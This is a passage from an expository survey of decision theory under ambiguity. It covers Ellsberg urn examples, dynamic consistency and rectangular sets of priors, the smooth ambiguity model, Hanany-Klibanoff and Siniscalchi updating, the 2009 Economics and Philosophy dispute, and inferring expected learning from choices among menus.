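In *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, the priors belong to a panel of experts advising a government. If every expert thinks policy f is better than policy g, the government chooses f. If they disagree, it judges each policy by the most pessimistic expert's estimate. The paper studies how to enlarge the panel so that the government never regrets a choice once a known piece of news arrives.

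The enlarged panel must meet two conditions. *Coherence* means that it must endorse whatever the old panel unanimously thought about bets on the news, and whatever the old panel will unanimously think once the news arrives. *Prudence* means that the new panel cannot agree on anything the old one did not, so every original expert keeps a veto. The largest panel that meets both conditions is the rectangular hull. Each new expert combines one original member's probabilities for the news with other members' posteriors after each piece of news.

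This makes the hull look less arbitrary, since it comes from conditions on agreement rather than from a wish to make the recursion work. But the conditions protect only certain kinds of agreement. All the original experts on the urn agree that black has probability 1/3, but this opinion isn't about the announcement and they won't share it afterward, so the enlarged panel can drop it. The paper treats the resulting change in today's choices as a proper response to increased ambiguity. Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci, whom it quotes, held instead that dynamic consistency is compelling only for comparisons that ambiguity does not affect.

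An agent might hope to avoid the problem by choosing a rectangular set *inside* the information it has. Riedel, Tallon and Vergopoulos (2017), in *Dynamically Consistent Preferences Under Imprecise Probabilistic Information*, show why this fails for the urn. They separate the set of probabilities that someone gives the agent from the set it selects and acts on. Suppose the selected set contains a prior with red probability a and another with red probability a′. Combining the first one's belief about "not yellow" with the second one's posterior gives black a probability of

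(1/3 + a) × (1/3) / (1/3 + a′).

This equals 1/3 only if a = a′. An agent that respects the known number of black balls and is dynamically consistent under this schedule must therefore use a single prior and ignore the ambiguity.

Riedel and colleagues think that gives up too much, and prefer to let the agent select priors outside the information given, which they call *overselection*. They limit it with two axioms. First, an agent given a single probability distribution must use it. Second, if one act is at least as good as another under every distribution in the given set, after conditioning on what the agent knows, it must be at least as good overall, provided the next signal determines the outcomes of both acts. Together with dynamic consistency, these axioms confine the agent to the rectangular hull. The agent then never adopts a posterior that the given information could not have produced,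 and if the given set is already rectangular, the agent never selects priors outside it.

The agent need not use the whole hull. It might act as though there were between 35 and 45 red balls, which narrows its probability range for black to between 5/17 and 17/45, or about 0.29 to 0.38. It would still choose black-or-yellow over red-or-yellow, at 0.625 against 0.622. A smaller set distorts the known odds less, but it cannot restore the second Ellsberg choice.

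### The smooth model

Not every theory of ambiguity has so simple a condition. In the *smooth ambiguity model*, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji introduced in 2005, the agent gives each prior μ a probability π(μ) and values an act f at

Σ π(μ) × φ(expected utility of f under μ), summing over the priors.

If the function φ is increasing and concave, the agent dislikes acts whose expected utility varies from one prior to another.

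Suppose an agent of this kind thinks the urn is equally likely to hold 30 or 50 red balls. Betting on red-or-yellow has an expected utility of 2/3 under both priors. Betting on black-or-yellow has an expected utility of 3/4 with 30 red balls and 7/12 with 50, which also average 2/3, so the agent prefers red-or-yellow if φ is strictly concave. After learning "not yellow", the agent might apply Bayes' rule to each prior and leave their weights equal. The expected utility is then 4/7 or 4/9 for black, and 3/7 or 5/9 for red. Since 4/7 is greater than 5/9 and 4/9 is greater than 3/7, the agent prefers black for every increasing φ and breaks its plan.

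Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, asked when this can be avoided, for a signal that reveals which of two events has occurred, each containing at least two states the agent thinks possible. Under some technical conditions, a smooth agent with a strictly concave φ can satisfy dynamic consistency and consequentialism if it sees no ambiguity about which event will occur, or none about what will happen within each event. If it sees ambiguity at both stages, φ must have the exponential form

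φ(z) = −k e^(−γz) + c, with k and γ positive.

An agent with this φ has *constant absolute ambiguity aversion*, meaning that adding the same utility to every outcome never changes its ranking of acts. All maxmin agents have this property.

The exponential agent's beliefs must also meet a condition that plays the same role as rectangularity. The agent must rank acts that differ only within an event the same way whatever probability it supposes the event to have. It is not generally enough to let beliefs about the event's probability and beliefs about what happens within it vary independently, as in a rectangular set. When the event is more probable, differences among the agent's beliefs about what happens within it have a larger effect on overall expected utility. The agent is then more averse to those differences, so its beliefs must be less spread out to compensate. In an example from Savochkin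 and colleagues, an event contains two states. When the event has probability 1/3, the agent thinks the first state's share of that probability is equally likely to be 1/3 or 2/3. When the event has probability 2/3, the agent gives each of those shares a weight of 1/4 and an even split a weight of 1/2.

One can instead apply the smooth formula stage by stage, as Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji did in 2009. This makes the agent dynamically consistent by construction, but its ranking of whole plans usually no longer fits the formula. The restriction on attitudes also applies outside the smooth model. In *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes* (2023), Marinacci, Principi and Stanca show that for choices about consumption over time, recursion always implies constant absolute ambiguity aversion if one extends the usual monotonicity axiom to many periods in the standard way. They propose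 a different monotonicity axiom that avoids this.

### When the original priors survive

Statisticians who use sets of priors face the same problem as the urn agent. They can choose the decision rule with the best worst case before seeing the data, or they can update every prior after seeing the data and then choose the action with the best worst case. The second method is often easier to compute, and it never leads them to abandon a rule they had chosen. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (Lim, 2026) shows that when all the priors give the data the same probabilities, the second method is equivalent to maxmin with a larger set of joint beliefs about the data and the unknown parameter. This larger set is the rectangular hull of the original set, for an agent that sees the data first. Lim asks when the enlargement does not change the agent's beliefs about the parameter itself.

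In Lim's example, a decision maker is considering a policy based on a study done elsewhere. The effect in the study population is −2 or 2 with equal probability, and the effect at home lies within 1 of it. Suppose the data point to the correct study effect 80% of the time. The decision maker also believes the effect at home is zero on average. So if the home effect averages t when the study effect is 2, it must average −t when the study effect is −2, where t can be anything from 1 to 3.

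After bad data, the expected effect at home is −0.8t + 0.2t = −0.6t, which is at worst −1.8, when t is 3. After good data it is 0.6t, which is at worst 0.6, when t is 1. Bad and good data are equally likely, so the worst cases average −0.6. Yet every prior in the original set puts the expected effect at zero. The enlarged set contains a belief on which t is 3 if the data are bad and 1 if they are good, which violates the restriction the decision maker started with. If the policy also brought a sure side benefit of 0.5, a decision maker using the original priors would prefer adopting it whatever the data showed to never adopting it, while one using the enlarged set would prefer never adopting it. More accurate data make the discrepancy larger.

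Lim's test for this is *Aumann plausibility*, which extends the idea of a plausible forecast from single priors to sets. Each signal leads to a set of posteriors. Taking one posterior from each set and weighting it by the probability of its signal gives an average, and the collection of all such averages must equal the original set of priors. Lim proves that this condition holds exactly when the enlarged set gives the same ranking as the original set to all actions that ignore the data.

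Lim's main theorem is that a set of priors passes this test exactly when it exhibits *partially identified ambiguity*. This condition applies to groups of parameter values that the data cannot distinguish. The agent must assign each group a single probability, so that all its ambiguity is within groups, and its beliefs within one group must not restrict its beliefs within another. The decision maker's belief in a zero average effect violates the last requirement, because it ties −t in one group to t in the other. Without that belief, the set passes. Lim concludes that statisticians should use the second method only for sets that pass the test, and proves that for such sets a more informative experiment is never worth less, as one would hope from Good's theorem.

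The agent with the two coin tosses fails for the same reason as the decision maker. It gives each result of the second toss a probability of 1/2, but because it knows the first toss is fair, each prior's posterior after heads determines that prior's posterior after tails. The urn agent passes if it expects to hear whether the ball is black, since all its ambiguity is between red and yellow, which the announcement does not distinguish. If it expects to hear whether the ball is yellow, its priors assign different probabilities to the announcement, so it has no single set of weights for averaging its posteriors.

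## 2007 to 2011: keeping the plan or foreseeing the change of mind

A rectangular set of priors makes the urn agent keep to its plans by changing its preferences before the news arrives, so it no longer makes the second Ellsberg choice. Two other theories leave those initial preferences unchanged. Hanany and Klibanoff give up consequentialism by letting the agent's plan help determine which priors it keeps, so that it still wants to carry out the plan. In Siniscalchi's theory, which gives up dynamic consistency, the agent changes its mind when the news arrives, but it foresees this and plans for it.

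### Updating to fit the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff use the weaker version of dynamic consistency, which compares the agent's plan g only with available acts that match it outside the event E. After the news, their agent is still a maxmin agent and ignores what acts would have paid in states it has ruled out. Machina's agent still counts the payoff on yellow. For Hanany and Klibanoff's agent, that payoff matters only indirectly, because the agent's plan and its alternatives determine which priors it updates.

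A prior *supports* the plan if, after Bayes' rule, it gives the plan at least as high an expected utility as each of those alternatives. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that an agent that applies Bayes' rule to some of its priors satisfies the axiom exactly when at least one of the priors it keeps supports the plan and none of the others it keeps gives the plan a lower expected utility after the news. The plan's worst case is then its expected utility under the supporting prior. Each alternative does no better than the plan under that prior, and its worst case can be no higher, so the agent has no reason to switch.

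When yellow pays 0, the urn agent plans to bet on black. The supporting priors are those with at most 40 red balls, since black is then at least as likely as red. If the agent keeps only these priors after hearing "not yellow", its posterior for black lies between 1/2 and 4/7. When yellow pays 1, it plans to bet on red. Under the same rule, it keeps only the priors with at least 40 red balls, and its posterior for black lies between 4/9 and 1/2. It carries out its plan in both problems.

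Such a rule always exists if every prior gives the event a positive probability and the agent can randomize among its options. The proof shows that at least one of the priors under which the plan does worst in advance must support it. Many rules satisfy the axiom, because the agent may discard more priors than it needs to. Hanany and Klibanoff choose the rule that discards the fewest, which gives the ranges above. If the agent's set of priors is rectangular for the news it receives, this rule keeps every prior and matches full Bayesian updating.

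The two ranges share the value 1/2. An agent that always treated black and red as equally likely after "not yellow" could therefore keep both plans without considering what yellow would have paid. Hanany and Klibanoff rule this out by adding a *hedge*, which pays 19/36 (about 0.53) on black or red and the same as the other bets on yellow. In advance, the hedge is worth about 0.31 when yellow pays 0 and about 0.65 when yellow pays 1. The agent's planned bets are worth more, at 1/3 and 2/3, so adding the hedge doesn't change its plans.

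Once the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, the hedge becomes a sure 0.53. The agent will stay with black only if its lowest posterior for black is at least 19/36, which requires keeping only priors with fewer than about 36 red balls. It will stay with red only if its lowest posterior for red is at least 19/36, which requires keeping only priors with more than about 44 red balls.

| | Yellow pays 0 | Yellow pays 1 |
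|---|---|---|
| Planned bet | Black | Red |
| Black's range under full Bayesian updating | 4/9 to 4/7 | 4/9 to 4/7 |
| Black's range if the agent keeps its plan | 1/2 to 4/7 | 4/9 to 1/2 |
| The same, with the hedge available | 19/36 to 4/7 | 4/9 to 17/36 |

When the hedge is available, the two ranges have no posterior for black in common. The agent receives the same information about the same urn in both problems, but the beliefs it may then hold depend on the problem.

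### Why the alternatives matter

Hanany and Klibanoff prove that the agent needs to remember more than its plan. Suppose the plan pays 2 on black, 1 on red and 1 on yellow. It is worth 4/3 under every prior, because red and yellow pay the same and their unknown split doesn't matter. In one problem, the agent could instead have traded some of its payoff on red for payoff on black, or the reverse, at a rate of one for one. In another, the rate was five units on red for four on black. The agent strictly prefers not to trade in either problem, since any trade would make red and yellow pay different amounts, and the plan's worth would then depend on the unknown split.

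Once the agent hears "not yellow", it no longer has that reason not to trade. At one for one, it will be content with its original plan only if its lowest posterior for black is exactly 1/2. If that posterior is higher, it will want more on black, and if lower, more on red. At five for four, the posterior must be exactly 5/9. The agent therefore needs different beliefs in the two problems to stay with the same plan after the same news.

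An expected-utility agent can update without considering which other acts are available, because Bayes' rule preserves its plans whatever the alternatives. A maxmin agent must consider them, though Hanany and Klibanoff show that it can ignore an alternative if another available act does at least as well in every remaining state and better in at least one.

Once the agent takes account of the alternatives, it doesn't also need to remember which of several equally good plans it chose. But if it forgets, it may have to discard more priors. In one example with two equally good plans, the posterior for a state may lie between 0.125 and 0.6 if the agent chose the first plan, and between 0.6 and about 0.78 if it chose the second. A rule that treats the two plans alike must set the posterior to exactly 0.6, which leaves no ambiguity.

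The one-for-one trade also shows why Hanany and Klibanoff chose a weak axiom. With a posterior of 1/2, the agent is indifferent between its plan and the trades, although it strictly preferred the plan in advance. So no rule that leaves the agent with maxmin preferences can always satisfy an axiom that requires strict preferences to stay strict. Hanany and Klibanoff prove the same for an axiom that preserves the agent's whole ranking of the available acts, and for one that compares the plan with acts that were never available. The theory therefore guarantees only that the agent will be willing to carry out the plan it chose.

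*Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* extends the approach to almost all models of ambiguity aversion, including the smooth model. A smooth agent need not discard any priors, because it can change their weights instead. Under the *smooth rule*, the new weight on a prior μ is proportional to

π(μ) × μ(E) × φ′(expected utility of g under μ) / φ′(expected utility of g under μ, given E),

where φ′ is the slope of φ. The first two factors are Bayes' rule applied to the weights. The ratio of slopes corrects for the way the agent's attitude to ambiguity would otherwise shift once it stopped counting the ruled-out states.

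Suppose a smooth agent with φ(z) = −e^(−z) thinks the urn is equally likely to hold 30 or 50 red balls. After the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, Bayes' rule gives the 30-ball prior a weight of about 0.44. The agent then very slightly prefers betting on black to betting on red in both problems, so it would abandon its plan to bet on red. The smooth rule gives the 30-ball prior a weight of about 0.47 if the agent planned to bet on black and about 0.41 if it planned to bet on red, which is just enough to make it prefer the planned bet in each case. Unlike maximum-likelihood updating, the smooth rule leads to the same beliefs however the evidence is split up.

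### The prior that supports a minimax rule

Statisticians call the decision rule with the best worst case a *minimax* rule. In the version without prior information, the set of priors contains every distribution over the states. It therefore includes priors that assign probability 1 to a single state, and no data compatible with that state can change them. If the data could occur in every state, full Bayesian updating leaves the whole set unchanged, so the statistician learns nothing.

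In 2026, Lim and Park asked what beliefs would make a statistician willing to follow her minimax rule after seeing the data. They treat the original choice as a game in which she picks a rule and Nature picks a prior that is as bad for her as possible. If the game has an equilibrium, Nature's choice is a *least favourable prior*. The minimax rule is the statistician's best reply to that prior, so a Bayesian with that prior would also choose it. A Bayesian has no reason to abandon such a rule after seeing the data, so the action it prescribes is still best once the statistician updates the least favourable prior, except on data to which that prior gave zero probability.

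The same reasoning applies when the set of priors is smaller, as with the urn. Suppose Nature picks the number of red balls between 30 and 50, and the agent can choose only black, red or a random mixture of the two. When yellow pays 0, any number from 30 to 40 limits the agent's expected payoff to 1/3, while a larger number would let it do better by betting on red. When yellow pays 1, any number from 40 to 50 limits the expected payoff to 2/3. After the agent learns "not yellow", these least favourable priors give black a probability between 1/2 and 4/7 in the first case and between 4/9 and 1/2 in the second, the same ranges as Hanany and Klibanoff's rule. Lim and Park note that the two approaches need not agree in general.

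A least favourable prior depends on the available rules and on how the statistician measures loss, and it may not represent what anyone believes. Lim and Park therefore use it to test a rule. A researcher can work out the posterior that would justify following her rule and ask whether she would be comfortable acting on it. If not, she can expect to abandon the rule, even if its guarantee looked good in advance. They propose choosing rules as a researcher would if she correctly predicted her preferences after seeing the data. This is Strotz's consistent planning, which Siniscalchi had already developed for agents facing ambiguity.

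### Foreseeing the change of mind

Siniscalchi's main example is close to the urn problem. The agent can wait to hear whether the ball is yellow and then bet on black or red, or it can take a safe half-bet. The half-bet pays 1/2 if the ball is black or red, and the same as the other bets if it is yellow. If the agent uses full Bayesian updating, it knows it will bet on black once it hears "not yellow", so waiting is worth exactly as much to it now as committing to black.

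| Option | Value if yellow pays 0 | Value if yellow pays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to black | 1/3 ≈ 0.333 | 7/12 ≈ 0.583 |
| Commit to red | 1/4 = 0.250 | 2/3 ≈ 0.667 |
| Half-bet | 7/24 ≈ 0.292 | 5/8 = 0.625 |
| Wait, then choose | 1/3 ≈ 0.333 | 7/12 ≈ 0.583 |

The agent waits if yellow pays 0 and takes the half-bet if yellow pays 1. In the second case, it would rather wait and then bet on red, but it knows it would not follow through. If it could commit to red now, it would give up as much as 2/3 − 7/12 = 1/12 to do so rather than hear the news first. Under Good's theorem, free evidence is never worth refusing, but the theorem assumes a single prior.

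This agent keeps the Ellsberg choices only as preferences between commitments. If it has to wait, it bets on black whatever yellow pays.

Economists usually describe consistent planning as a game between an agent's present and future selves. Siniscalchi objects that this gives up the idea of a single decision maker. It also relies on the agent's beliefs about its future choices, which nobody can observe directly, and which its ranking of acts does not reveal. The solution is to ask the agent to rank whole decision trees before any news arrives. Suppose yellow pays 1 and the agent ranks three trees as follows:

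commit to red ≻ wait and choose ∼ commit to black.

The agent can still choose red if it waits, and it thinks red is the better bet. Yet it values waiting no more than committing to black. The natural explanation is that it expects to choose black.

The same method can recover the agent's later preferences in more detail. Suppose that after "not yellow" the agent will choose between a bet on black and a sure amount y. If it now values this tree the same as a commitment to y, it expects to take the sure amount, and if it values the tree the same as a commitment to black, it expects to take the bet. By varying y, an observer finds that the agent expects to switch from the bet to the sure amount at 4/9, which is what it will think a bet on black is worth. For a bet on red, the switch comes at 3/7, so the observer can tell that the agent will prefer black without seeing it choose after the news.

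A single comparison may not be enough, because the agent might be indifferent between the two commitments for some other reason. Siniscalchi's definition therefore uses a range of sure amounts and requires the same answer whatever the agent would receive if the event did not occur. One theorem gives the conditions on the agent's ranking of trees under which this method yields a consistent set of later preferences. The agent's tastes for sure amounts must not change when news arrives, and it must correctly predict its choices between a tree and a sure amount. Its ranking of acts need not satisfy P2. Like any method that infers later preferences from present ones, this one identifies only what the agent expects to prefer, so the observer must still assume that the agent is right.

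Consistent planning then follows from three axioms. The main one, *sophistication*, says that removing options the agent will strictly reject later must not change how much it values the tree now. In the urn problem, removing the later bet on red changes nothing, whereas removing the later bet on black raises the value of waiting from 7/12 to 2/3. The second axiom says that unattractive options available at the start do not make the tree worse. The third says that an agent that will be indifferent between options later follows the preference it has now.

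The sophistication axiom does not apply to ties, and the urn shows why. An agent that updates by Kovach's rule with a threshold of 0.8 will be indifferent between black and red after learning "not yellow", so it can carry out its plan, and waiting is worth 2/3 when yellow pays 1. If the axiom also applied to ties, removing either bet would have to leave the value of waiting unchanged. Committing to red and committing to black would then have to be equally good in advance, but the agent values red at 2/3 and black at 7/12. Siniscalchi proves that, under mild conditions, an agent that satisfies this stronger axiom must also satisfy P2 for every event it might learn, which rules out the Ellsberg choices.

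### Information against commitment

Siniscalchi explains the refusal of free evidence as a trade-off between information and commitment. Information lets the agent match its choice to the facts, but the agent may then use it in a way it would not have wanted beforehand. The agent refuses the evidence when the second effect is larger.

In one of the paper's examples, the agent sees a signal that usually matches a hidden state, then guesses whether the state is A or B and wins 1 if the guess is right. Suppose the signal is right with probability 0.9 under every prior. One prior assigns probability 0.9 to the signal and the state both being A, and another assigns 0.9 to both being B. Each of the two possible mistakes has probability 0.05 under both priors. The agent's set of priors contains these two and all mixtures of them.

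Before the signal arrives, following it is worth 0.9. Suppose the agent then sees an A signal and applies Bayes' rule to each prior. Under the second prior, an A signal occurs only by mistake, so the state must be B and the worst-case value of guessing A is 0. The worst case for guessing B comes from the first prior and is 0.05/0.95, or about 0.05. The agent therefore guesses B, and by the same reasoning it guesses A after a B signal. It knows in advance that it will always guess against the signal, even though it expects the signal to be right 90% of the time.

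| | Value | Gain from the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Guess without the signal | 0.05 | – |
| See the signal, with a commitment to follow it | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| See the signal and then choose freely | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The agent still accepts the signal, because betting against it is slightly better than guessing without it. But it loses almost all of the signal's potential value, even though its forecast is correct. The loss comes from full Bayesian updating, which is only one of the rules that Siniscalchi's framework allows. Hanany and Klibanoff's agent would follow the signal and get the full 0.9, because that was its plan.

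### The 2009 dispute

In 2009, *Economics and Philosophy* published several papers on whether behaviour of this kind could be rational. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argued that anyone who counts the Ellsberg choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would call absurd. Their test of rationality, which they took from Gilboa and Schmeidler, is whether people would regret a choice after someone explained its implications. They set out their examples in an earlier version, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008).

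They first object that sunk costs affect the choices of a dynamically consistent agent with Ellsberg preferences. Suppose the urn agent can pay a fee in advance to raise the payoff on yellow from 0 to 1. It then learns whether the ball is yellow and, if not, bets on black or red. If it doesn't pay, its best plan is to bet on black, which is worth 1/3. If it pays, its best plan is to bet on red, which is worth 2/3 minus the fee. It therefore pays a fee of 0.3 but refuses to pay 0.4. After "not yellow", an agent that paid bets on red and one that refused bets on black, even though the fee can't be recovered and both face the same remaining payoffs.

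But the agent's bet depends on what yellow would have paid, not on the fee. It would still bet on red if it were given the payoff on yellow for free, and it would still bet on black if it had paid 0.3 and got nothing in return. Machina and Hammond disagreed about this same dependence. Calling it a sunk-cost error adds little for someone who already sides with Machina. Under maxmin expected utility, subtracting the same utility from every outcome never reverses a choice. The sunk-cost charge applies more literally to models of ambiguity in which it can.

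Al-Najjar and Weinstein have a better argument against Hanany and Klibanoff's rule as an account of belief. After learning "not yellow", the agent may think that black has a probability of at least 1/2 or at most 1/2, depending on a payoff it can no longer receive. They ask how the agent could justify discarding different priors in the two cases when it has learned the same fact in both. They also complain that the rule is circular. The agent has to find its best plan before it can update, so the updated beliefs cannot help it decide what to do. A Bayesian can instead wait to see what happens and then work out only the choice it faces.

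Siniscalchi, who wrote one of the replies to the critique, has a related worry that in theories that drop consequentialism, the same news may seem to remove all ambiguity in one tree and leave some in another. Hanany and Klibanoff give an example in which yellow pays 0 and the agent can also choose an option that pays 4/7 if the ball is black or red. In advance, this option and the bet on black are both worth 1/3. If the agent takes the new option and must remain indifferent between the two after "not yellow", it has to give black a probability of exactly 4/7, as though it knew there were 30 red balls. Without the extra option, it could keep every prior with between 30 and 40 red balls. Hanany and Klibanoff treat the requirement that ties remain ties as optional, but the example shows that the agent's posterior may have little to do with the evidence.

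They defend their rules by arguing that an agent choosing an updating rule in advance would want one of them, because no other kind of rule serves the agent's present preferences better. This gives the agent a reason to *want* certain beliefs after the news, but no reason to think the urn contains more red balls when yellow pays 1. The rule makes more sense as a way to carry out a resolution, as McClennen recommended, than as a way to learn about the urn.

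The other main charge, aversion to information, applies to Siniscalchi's agent, which would pay up to 1/12 not to hear whether the ball is yellow. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think that a statistician who chose to ignore free data should be embarrassed. They accept that people sometimes have good reason to limit their own future choices. A player in a game may do so to influence an opponent, and a smoker may throw away cigarettes because reasoning cannot remove the craving. But an agent creates its own representation of uncertainty, so if it foresees that this representation will lead it to ruin a good plan, it can change the representation instead of avoiding the evidence.

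Siniscalchi replies that the agent's behaviour looks paradoxical only if one considers its ranking of acts alone. Its ranking of decision trees is that of a single agent weighing information against commitment, as other sophisticated agents with changing preferences do. This makes the behaviour coherent but does not fully answer the objection about where the conflict comes from. The smoker's conflict comes from a later desire that the smoker must take as given, while the urn agent's comes only from its habit of applying Bayes' rule to every prior and then judging each act by the worst case.

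The critics' advice to change the representation is hard to follow because each change has a drawback. If the agent updates to fit its plan, it is open to the first objection. If it adopts a rectangular set, it can no longer make the second Ellsberg choice. Al-Najjar and Weinstein add that this approach leaves difficult news off the schedule and doesn't specify what the agent should do if such news arrives anyway. If the agent fails to foresee its change of mind, a bookmaker can charge it for switching back and forth.

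| Agent | Bet after "not yellow" depends on what yellow would have paid | Pays to avoid free evidence | Loses to the bookmaker's swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates to fit its plan | Yes | No | No |
| Full Bayesian, foresees its change of mind | No | Yes | No |
| Full Bayesian, does not foresee it | No | No | Yes |
| Rectangular hull, news on schedule | No | No | No, but it gives up an Ellsberg choice |

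Al-Najjar and Weinstein treat the Ellsberg choices as mistakes. In ordinary life, someone who offers a bet often knows more than the person who accepts it, or can influence the odds. Avoiding bets with unknown odds is then a sensible habit, and people may carry it into a laboratory where nobody can rig the urn. This explanation needs no new theory of rational choice, and it links ambiguity aversion to whether an opponent could manipulate the odds. On this view, the urn agent has no reason to preserve its ambiguity aversion and should pick a prior, which will remove the conflict between its plans.

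The replies disagreed about how much of the theory this criticism undermined. Mukerji (2009), in *Foundations of Ambiguity and Economic Modelling*, answered that many of the critics' main arguments do not apply to a number of the newer models of ambiguity. In the working-paper version, Mukerji also argued that the critics had focused too narrowly on Ellsberg's examples, which are not the best illustrations of why reasonable people might be sensitive to ambiguity. That is a fair point about economics in general, since a firm deciding whether to enter a new market, for example, has no known proportions from which to construct a prior. But it doesn't settle what the firm should do when it gets partial news, and any theory that produces the Ellsberg choices has to specify this for the urn.

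Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agreed with the critics that existing theories had not shown the Ellsberg choices to be rational responses to ambiguity. But he proposed that a rational agent should seek choices that are robust to its uncertainty, instead of trying to avoid ambiguity. On this view, what an agent should choose can depend on its other options, even where this breaks the usual rules of consistent choice. The other options also matter in Hanany and Klibanoff's theory, but there they affect what the agent believes.

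Al-Najjar and Weinstein answered the replies in a rejoinder the same year. They had acknowledged in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* that it is important to ask where beliefs come from and how people should handle doubts about their models. They objected to theories that make the answer a matter of taste and then call the resulting sets of priors "beliefs".

Much of the disagreement depends on whether an agent can choose how it will update. If it can, then by its present preferences it should update to fit its plan, since betting on red when yellow pays 1 is worth 2/3 and the half-bet only 5/8. But an agent that could bind itself to an updating rule could presumably bind itself to a bet on red, and would not need the rule. If its beliefs will instead follow the evidence whatever it decides now, it can only foresee how they will change, and it may have good reason to refuse the evidence.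 Hill later offered an account of refusing evidence based on the information the agent itself has in mind.

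## 2006 to 2014: reading expected learning from choices among menus

Siniscalchi's observer found out what an agent expects to prefer by asking it to rank decision trees before any news arrived. For an agent with a single prior, the same approach can recover the whole forecast from very simple trees, in which the agent sees evidence and then chooses an act from a set called a *menu*. How much the agent values a menu of several acts depends on what it expects to learn, because it can use the evidence to choose among them. Its ranking of single acts reveals nothing about the evidence it expects, because a single act leaves it no later choice.

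### What a menu is worth

Dillenberger, Lleras and colleagues (2014), in *A Theory of Subjective Learning*, measure payoffs in units of utility between 0 and 1. An agent that holds the posterior x when it chooses from the menu F will take the act with the highest expected utility under x. In advance, it values the menu at

V(F) = Σₓ r(x) × [max over f in F of Σₛ x(s) f(s)],

where r(x) is the probability its forecast gives to x. Good used nearly the same expression for the value of waiting, but he took the signals as known. Here an observer has to infer them from the agent's choices.

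Suppose the firm's prior probability of high demand is 0.5 and its survey is right 80% of the time. Its menu contains two acts, a ticket that pays 1 if demand is high and a sure payment of 0.6. Committing to the ticket is worth 0.5, and committing to the sure payment is worth 0.6. If the firm can choose after seeing the survey, it will take the ticket after a good result and the sure payment after a bad one, so the menu is worth 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. A firm that expected to learn nothing would value the same menu at 0.6.

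Dillenberger and colleagues prove that an agent's ranking of menus fits the formula for some forecast if and only if it satisfies six axioms. Three are routine: the ranking is complete and transitive, it is continuous, and the agent is not indifferent among all menus. The others require the following:

- Mixing two menus with a third, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- Adding acts to a menu never makes it worse.
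- Adding an act that pays no more in any state than one already on the menu makes no difference.

They also prove that only one forecast fits. The two-state case shows why. Suppose the menu holds the ticket and a sure amount c, and the observer raises c slowly from 0 to 1. A small increase in c benefits the firm only if it ends up taking the sure amount, which happens when its posterior is below c. So the menu's value rises at a rate equal to the probability that the posterior is below c. For this firm the rate is 0 until c reaches 0.2, then 0.5 until c reaches 0.8, then 1. Each jump occurs at a possible posterior, and its size is that posterior's probability, so the firm expects a posterior of 0.2 or 0.8, each with probability 0.5.

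Dillenberger and colleagues suggest that a regulator could look for insider trading by comparing how much an employee values restricted and unrestricted company stock. Restricted stock can't be sold before a public announcement, so it is a menu with one act. Unrestricted stock adds the option of selling at the market price. An employee who expects only public news should value the two equally, apart from an allowance for surprise announcements. An employee who will pay noticeably more for the unrestricted stock expects private information.

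### Where the prior comes from

If the menu contains a single act f, there is nothing to maximize, and the formula becomes

V({f}) = Σₛ [Σₓ r(x) x(s)] f(s).

The term in brackets is the average posterior in the agent's forecast, so the agent ranks commitments by expected utility under that average. An observer who infers the agent's prior from its bets will find the same average, so the forecast in this model is plausible by construction.

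The hopeful firm, which gives a good survey probability 0.7 but keeps its prior of 0.5, therefore cannot satisfy all six axioms. It values a commitment to the ticket at 0.5. If it values menus by its forecast, adding a second act that pays nothing in either state raises the value to 0.62, even though the firm will never choose that act. If the ticket instead pays when demand is low, adding the same useless act lowers the value from 0.5 to 0.38. An agent that pays to add or remove an option that it could never use and can freely ignore reveals that its forecast disagrees with its prior.

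An observer could miss the gap if the firm also valued its commitments using its forecast. Its choices would then match those of a consistent agent with a prior of 0.62, and the observer could detect the gap only from the firm's stated prior of 0.5. A ranking of menus also cannot show that a signal model is false, because the agent ranks the menus before it sees a signal.

### Who expects to learn more

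One agent has *more preference for flexibility* than another if it prefers keeping a menu to committing to an act whenever the other does. Dillenberger and colleagues prove that this holds exactly when the first agent's forecast is a *mean-preserving spread* of the second's, meaning that splitting each of the second agent's posteriors into several that average to it can produce the first agent's forecast. For example, the forecast of a firm whose survey is right 90% of the time is a mean-preserving spread of the 80% firm's, because 0.8 is an average of 0.9 and 0.1 with weights of 7/8 and 1/8. The result turns David Blackwell's theorem of the 1950s, which ranks experiments by their usefulness in every decision, into a statement about choices. Two agents can be ranked this way only if they have the same prior.

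Many pairs of agents are not comparable, because each agent values some menus more than the other does. The firm whose survey comes back good 95% of the time when demand is high and 45% when it is low also has a prior of 0.5, but its posteriors are about 0.68 and 0.08. If the alternative to the ticket is a sure 0.7, the 80% firm values the menu at 0.75 and this firm at only 0.7, since it would not take the ticket even after a good result. If the alternative is a sure 0.15, the 80% firm always takes the ticket and values the menu at 0.5, while this firm values it at 0.52.

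A firm that expects to learn more may pay less for an extra option. Suppose a menu has two tickets, one that pays 1 if demand is high and one that pays 1 if demand is low. The 80% firm values this menu at 0.8 and would pay 0.05 to add a sure payment of 0.85. A firm that expects to learn demand exactly already values the menu at 1, so it would pay nothing for the addition.

Choices among menus can also show whether the signal reveals an event, as an announcement about the urn does. The observer can test whether the agent expects to be able to tell two states apart by comparing the value it places on committing to a bet that wins in both states with the value it places on a menu of two bets, each of which wins in one. Suppose an agent with a single prior thinks the urn holds 40 red, 40 black and 40 yellow balls and expects to hear whether the ball drawn is yellow. A bet on black or yellow is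 worth 2/3. The menu of a bet on black and a bet on yellow is also worth 2/3, because the agent will choose yellow if it hears that the ball is yellow and black otherwise. A bet on black or red is worth 2/3 too, but the menu of a bet on black and a bet on red is worth only 1/3. The observer can infer that the agent expects to distinguish yellow from black but not red from black.

The same test detects information that is not a partition of the colours. Suppose the agent will hear "not red" or "not yellow", with a coin toss deciding which if the ball is black. The menu of bets on red and yellow is worth 2/3, as much as the commitment, so the test separates those colours. But the menu of bets on black and red is worth only 1/2, as is the menu of bets on black and yellow, so the test groups black with both red and yellow. A partition that did this would also have to group red with yellow.

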